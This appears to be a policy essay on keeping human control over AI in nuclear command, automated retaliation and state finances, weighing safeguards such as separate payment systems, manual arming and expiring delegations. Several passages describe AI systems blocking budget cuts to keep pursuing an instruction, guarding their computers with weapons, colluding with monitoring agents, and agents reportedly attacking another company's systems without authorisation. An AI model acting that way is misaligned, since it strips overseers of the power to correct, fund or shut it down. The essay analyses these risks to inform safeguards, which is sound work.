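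In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would have been firmer than a policy, barring federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) also argues for writing human oversight into law, because a new administration can change a policy on its own.

Executive policy has changed slightly. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that it would keep one "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions. Both promises cover the information that reaches the president, which the US–China sentence does not. But the earlier one required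 a person at every critical step, while the later one could arguably be met by one person among many automated steps. This difference matters because AI is already in use. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling Congress in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission.

Some accounts describe Russia as the only one of the five NPT nuclear powers without such a commitment. Russia told the same 2026 conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. Perimeter probably leaves the last step to officers in the bunker, which would satisfy that wording. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle. The Arms Control Association lists no similar statement from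 Israel or North Korea.

In resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control of command systems that use AI (quoted in Kimball). The resolution adds that such systems should not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. This recommendation is not binding. Kimball considers the informal talks under a second resolution, 80/58, which covers military AI more broadly, inconclusive so far.

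Governments have also met at three summits on responsible military AI, in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the 2024 Seoul document, which calls for human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The United States and China reportedly did not sign the 2026 A Coruña declaration, and Kimball finds American, Russian and Chinese support for the process lacking. The first draft of a separate American-led declaration on military AI, in 2023, had a sentence on nuclear weapons that the published version omits. The Irregular Warfare Center reports that the United States has not rescinded that declaration but seems to give it little attention.

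The main American rule for conventional weapons is a Pentagon directive. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* quotes its requirement that autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires realistic testing. It doesn't specify what level of judgment is appropriate, so it would not clearly forbid drones that retaliated automatically.

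| Text | Nuclear launch decision | Information used in the decision | Conventional retaliation | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | Covered | Not covered | General call for prudence | Political promise |
| Section 1638 | Covered | AI allowed in early warning | Not covered | Statement of policy |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | National policy |
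| UN resolution 80/23 | Covered | Human oversight of command systems | Not covered | Recommendation |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | Not its main subject | Not covered | "Appropriate" human judgement | Binds the department |

None of these texts deals with public money. Automatic sanctions or mobilisation would fall under each country's constitution and budget law, even though either could provoke a war.

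### What would make human control checkable?

Governments can agree on human control partly because no one has defined it precisely. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds no shared definition. Russia has opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define it. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, describes progress towards an agreement among nuclear states as modest. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements have to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

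Kimball, who directs the association, has suggested some possible safeguards. AI that helps detect attacks should have no physical connection to launch authority. Command systems should automatically block any step towards nuclear use that lacks human approval. AI should not choose nuclear targets before or during a war. Governments should report on their use of AI to a standing group of experts.

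Physical separation is the easiest of these to check, at least for a country's own inspectors, who can trace every cable from the warning computers to see whether any reaches the launch equipment. But a warning system with no connection to the missiles can still lead a president to fire them.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes a different kind of standard, a ceiling on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch. The idea comes from civil nuclear regulation, where officials judge a plant by its safety performance. Engineers could estimate the probability from the parts of the system, since the earlier figure of 6,000 years rules out measuring it by waiting for accidents.

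Suppose officers receive a serious false warning once every ten years and wrongly confirm one in 100 of these warnings, and the code locks fail to stop one in 1,000 of the resulting launch attempts. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is then one in a million. Now suppose the same AI model produces both the warning and the summary that officers use to check it, so that they wrongly confirm half of the false warnings. The risk rises fiftyfold, to one in 20,000, although a human is still in the loop. Calculating the risk would reveal this weakness, which the slogan "human in the loop" obscures. However, a fully automatic system could also pass such a test if its designers produced a low enough estimate, and much of that estimate would rest on guesses.

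Some parts are easier to measure. For example, drills could test whether officers stop realistic false alarms. If officers treated the drills as real and stopped about 60 false alarms in a row, their commanders could be 95% confident that the officers would miss fewer than one in 20 similar alarms.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, wants governments to do this kind of work through fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of everything that could lead to an accidental or unauthorised launch. The group thinks the usual debate about launch authority is too narrow, because AI is also entering intelligence, targeting and cyber operations. If AI speeds up decisions so much that people need AI to keep up, it is unclear whether they are still in control. A review would have to question assumptions that older reviews could take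 for granted, for instance that systems behave as designed.

The main practical advantage of a fail-safe review, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, is that each country can review its own forces without negotiating with anyone. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) makes a related case for self-imposed limits, since rivals would find limits on AI hard to verify. A fail-safe review helps a government find its own mistakes, but it reassures a rival much less, because the findings would be secret and the rival could not tell whether anyone had acted on them.

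The former command-centre officer writing in Townhall would therefore base treaties on things outsiders can observe, such as military deployments and forbidden missions, because inspectors could never examine every line of code. He also thinks deterrence works better if adversaries know that a human government still decides, since opaque systems make miscalculation more likely. A state that proved this to its rivals would lower their fear of an accident, but it would also show them that someone could still call off its retaliation.

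## What happens when one system controls both money and force?

Governments have promised human control of nuclear launches mainly to prevent accidental wars. Relying on people also protects a country from its own leaders. A ruler who wants to seize or keep power illegally needs soldiers to obey and officials to pay for the operation, and either group can refuse. If AI systems did both jobs, whoever controlled them would no longer need the soldiers or officials to cooperate.

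### Soldiers who won't shoot and officials who won't pay

In March 1920 the German government began dissolving the Freikorps, armed groups of former servicemen. The commander of one of them, the Ehrhardt Brigade, refused to obey and marched on Berlin to install a nationalist civil servant, Wolfgang Kapp, as head of government. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Government forced to flee Berlin*, the regular army would not fire on men it saw as comrades, so the ministers called for a general strike and fled to Stuttgart.

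By 15 March Berlin had no traffic, electricity, gas or water. Ministry officials stayed loyal to the elected government, and the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to pay the plotters, as German History in Documents and Images records. Kapp gave up on 17 March. The soldiers' refusal had helped him take the capital, but he couldn't govern it without workers, officials or money. Nobody can tell how much the bank's decision mattered compared with the strike.

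South Korea came close to a similar crisis on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, which lasted six hours. He ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025). Soldiers smashed windows and scuffled with protesters, but enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down unanimously (WBHM, *South Korea’s president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law*).

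The research organisation Forethought thinks commanders who refused orders that night probably prevented something much worse (*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*). But the national police chief complied and sent officers to keep lawmakers out of the building, for which the Constitutional Court later removed him (Associated Press, *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*, 2025).

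Automation could make illegal orders more likely to be carried out by reducing the number of people who must obey them. As a rough example, suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, each with an 80% chance of obeying an illegal order. If they decide independently, all 20 obey only about 1% of the time. If a single operator with the same 80% chance of obeying can direct those forces through software, the orders are carried out 80% of the time. The true difference would be smaller because real commanders watch one another, and each is more likely to obey if the others do.

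The deterrence argument has a problem here. An automated threat is believable abroad because nobody can refuse to carry it out, but this also means that nobody at home can block a coup by refusing orders. How much this matters depends on what else the system can do. Someone plotting a coup can't occupy a parliament with nuclear missiles, or pay supporters from a fund that can buy only artillery shells. An AI system that directs drones inside the country and also runs the treasury's payments would be extremely useful to a plotter, whereas Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, would be of little use because it has fixed conditions and a single purpose.

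People could lose control of such a system in three ways: a leader or insider could turn it against the constitution, the system could pursue aims that nobody gave it, or citizens could slowly lose influence over a state that no longer depends on them.

### A leader who needs nobody's help

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways to seize power. A head of government could openly order AI systems built to be loyal to him personally and use them to replace soldiers and officials. Someone who helps build the systems could make them loyal to himself, and they would conceal this until he was ready to act. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover or develop new weapons.

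Control of public money would help a leader at each stage of a coup. He could stop payments to the courts and parliament, reward his supporters, and buy parts for his drones without an official's signature. Forethought points out that solving the alignment problem would not prevent this, because an AI system that faithfully served a leader staging a coup would still be disastrous. The company that made the system might not notice the misuse, since government contracts often forbid it to keep any data on how officials use its product.

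Nobody is known to have carried out a coup with AI, so the evidence is indirect. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI in Government* that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), set up under President Trump and led for a time by Elon Musk, used AI more to consolidate power than to help the public. They describe an AI tool meant to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. They also say the administration fired independent inspectors general and disrupted Congress's spending instructions.

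Their essay openly criticizes the administration, and they acknowledge that DOGE produced few successful examples of automation. Most of the actions the essay objects to were carried out by people rather than AI. The case is therefore better evidence that leaders may want to use AI against institutional checks than that today's AI can overcome those checks.

A sceptic could also say that this argument overstates how reliably human armies resist coups. Soldiers have carried out many coups, and the regular army did not defend the government against Kapp. An AI system trained to protect the constitution might have refused to help either Kapp or Yoon, uninfluenced by comradeship or fear for its career. But somebody with access to the system's training or instructions could change every copy in a single update, whereas a leader has to win over soldiers one unit at a time. Whether automation makes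 a coup harder or easier depends largely on who can make that update.

### A system with aims nobody gave it

An AI system can acquire goals in training that its designers did not intend. If it controlled only weapons, people could still stop it by cutting off money for fuel, repairs and electricity. If it controlled only money, police could enter the data centre and switch the system off. A system that controlled both could pay to supply its weapons and use them to guard its computers.

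Suppose a government tells a system to keep the country's deterrent working at all times. A cut to the system's budget would stop it from doing so. Even a system with no ambition for power might block the cut because it followed the instruction too literally.

In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its AI agents had likely attacked another company's computers, which it had not authorised. A defence ministry should therefore not assume that instructions and network barriers will keep a capable agent within its assigned task. But those agents controlled no weapons, and the incident does not show that they were trying to gain power. The incident has little bearing on a missile battery that follows a fixed rule. It is most relevant to general-purpose agents that can write software and reach other computers, particularly if officials gave the same agents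 access to both payments and military networks.

The best reason for doubt is that overstepping a task is very different from running a country. To hold power, a system would have to keep the same unauthorised goal for months, hide it from inspectors and coordinate many copies of itself. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that AI systems can do all of this.

A coup might make it easier for an AI system to escape human control. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to supervise it. He will already have dismissed the officers and officials who might have noticed that the system was no longer following his orders.

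### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the state even if no leader broke the law and every AI system did as its operators asked. States have had to take their citizens into account because they needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights.

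AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose less by neglecting its people. If machines did the work of police and soldiers, the government would have fewer people in uniform to keep satisfied. Ministers would have ordinary reasons for each of these changes, such as saving money or keeping up with a foreign rival. Elections could continue, but the winners might depend on AI advice that neither they nor the voters could check.

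A strike like the one that helped defeat Kapp does less harm to a government that depends less on workers. If taxes on wages supply 80% of a government's revenue, a strike by half the workforce costs it 40% of its income and stops the trains and power stations. If those taxes supply 10% and machines run the power stations, the same strike costs it 5%.

Kulveit and colleagues think the political problem could get worse if the state protected people from the economic effects, for instance by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Citizens who once financed the government would then depend on it for their living, which would give it economic power over them. An AI system that controlled both those payments and the police could cut off a protester's income as well as have them arrested.

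The closest historical evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than taxes and are often less responsive to their citizens. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so a state with strong institutions may keep them when its income changes. Oil states also still need people to staff their armies and ministries, so none of them shows what would happen if a government needed neither taxpayers nor soldiers.

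Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. He notes that the scenarios include feedback that worsens the loss of influence, but not the resistance that might slow or reverse it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as did farm workers in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries, with the European Union's employment and welfare protections perhaps softening the effects there.

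Jedlička makes a good case that people wouldn't lose power smoothly and worldwide. He doesn't claim that resistance will succeed, and he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often brief. His objection is also weaker once a state has automated its police and treasury, because strikes and refusals work by withholding labour that the state needs. Resistance would have the best chance before then. A government that introduced the system as protection against a foreign enemy might find it easier to avoid public argument about it, especially if it kept the details secret.

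### Should states ban remotely controlled weapons?

One way to keep rulers dependent on people is to require a person to be physically present whenever a weapon fires. The blog essay *If you are worried about dangerous AI you should be in favour* supports this requirement and treats remotely controlled weapons as no safer than autonomous ones, because a hostile AI system that was good at hacking could take over either. A human pilot would hopefully refuse a plausible order to bomb his own parliament, whereas a hijacked drone would carry it out.

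The same reasoning applies to a leader with legitimate access. He can direct many remote weapons alone from a single room, but to use crewed aircraft and tanks he would have to persuade their crews. A ban would not have stopped the Ehrhardt Brigade, which was a force of armed men in the streets; it would only ensure that a plotter still needed such men.

Giving up drones would be a serious military disadvantage. They spare crews and can help a smaller country hold off a larger one, and both sides have relied on them in Ukraine. The essay favors an international treaty because it anticipates the objection that an enemy would keep its drones whatever its rivals did. Compliance would be hard to verify, since a soldier can attach explosives to a drone bought in a shop. The essay also argued for acting while arsenals were still very limited, but that opportunity has largely passed.

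Its fallback proposals are more practical. States would keep strictly limited stocks of remote weapons, examine purchases more closely and require people to arm the weapons by hand. If a base holds 500 unarmed drones and each of ten teams can arm one every five minutes, the teams can arm 120 an hour. Carrying out an order to attack the capital would therefore take many people several hours. Someone who broke into the network would control only the drones that were already armed.

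Manual arming makes most sense for weapons stored at home in peacetime, because a coup would take place there and a few hours' delay usually does little harm. The delay would do more harm in a country that expects a surprise attack, which is also the country most likely to want an automated deterrent. Manual arming would not suit front-line units, which need weapons ready at all times, or automatic guns that protect ships from missiles.

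Forethought mentions other limits on autonomous weapons, including a cap on how much force any one person may command, and geofencing, which prevents a weapon from operating in a defined area. A drone that couldn't fire inside its own country could still retaliate abroad. But geofencing would hold only if the leader couldn't order a technician to remove it. Forethought also notes that the Pentagon could withdraw its directive on autonomous weapons at any time.

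### Keeping the purse apart from the weapons

The simplest safeguard is to use separate systems for money and force. The treasury's system would release funds only under rules set by parliament, and the military's system could not make payments. The two would need different administrators and preferably different AI models, because copies of one model could make the same errors. Two copies of one model, both answering to the president, would provide very little protection. AI agents meant to check each other may also collude, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

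Control of money would also be a weaker check on machines than it was on Kapp. Unlike soldiers, drones don't need wages, so an automated force could operate until it ran out of fuel, ammunition or spare parts. Cutting off its funds might stop a long occupation but not a coup that was over in a day.

A second safeguard is to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Forethought supports research on such "law-following AI" but notes that nobody has settled which laws it should follow or how it should decide whether an action would break them. In the South Korean case, the Constitutional Court upheld Yoon's removal four months after he declared martial law, while a system commanding troops that night would have had minutes to decide whether its orders were lawful. But it would not have needed to rule on the whole decree. An order to drag elected lawmakers out of parliament is much easier to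 recognise as illegitimate, so a short list of forbidden actions might work better than a general duty to obey the law.

Requiring the system to obey the law could also weaken the deterrent. If a state threatens to destroy an enemy's cities, a system trained to follow the laws of war might refuse to carry out the threat. An adversary that knew about the training would have reason to doubt the threat. Barring the system only from domestic abuses would avoid this problem.

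Requiring several key-holders makes an illegal order harder to carry out, but only if the leader can't choose them. Suppose three people must approve any use of force at home, and each would approve an unlawful order with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, the order goes through 0.8% of the time. If the leader can replace two of them with supporters who approve every order, the figure rises to 20%. Parliament, the courts and the armed forces could each appoint one key-holder for a fixed term. The state could use a different, faster procedure for retaliation abroad.

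Detailed records would help the key-holders and the courts. Forethought argues that AI systems should be easier to audit than people, because they automatically leave records that other systems can search for suspicious behaviour. An alert sent straight to a parliamentary committee might expose a plot while its organisers were still preparing, but it could come too late once troops were moving.

Expiry dates would prevent a temporary delegation from becoming permanent through neglect. The system's authority would end on a set date unless the legislature renewed it. Forethought suggests them for a government-led AI project but does not assess how well they would work. The US Constitution similarly forbids Congress to fund armies for more than two years at a time.

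An adversary could wait for the system's authority to expire, so the state would have to renew it early. If parliament granted authority for three years and voted every year on whether to extend it, the adversary would always see at least two years remaining. But if parliament refused to renew because a leader had abused the system, that leader would also have two years left to use it. A shorter term would protect citizens better but weaken the threat. Hammond and colleagues list limiting the power to make commitments among the ways to reduce the risks of threats and mistaken commitments between AI agents, whereas automated deterrence is meant to increase that power.

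The expiry date would also have to shut the system down, not just make its use illegal. The software could require a new code from the legislature every year. A leader who already commanded the weapons might still take the code by force, so lawmakers would need to withhold it before he had that much control.

The US Congress could renew the delegation through the annual defence bill. Forethought sees these bills as a good opportunity to introduce rules for military AI, since Congress has to pass one every year. The same pressure could turn renewal into a formality, because a legislator who wanted to end the delegation would have to vote against the whole bill. A separate vote would let legislators oppose the delegation without opposing the rest of the bill.

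Each of these safeguards somewhat reduces speed or military power. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that keeps them may fall behind one that doesn't. Forethought shares the concern and favours rules that add protection without slowing adoption much. Manual arming at home bases and a separate payment system for the treasury come closest to this, because neither would much delay retaliation against a foreign attack.
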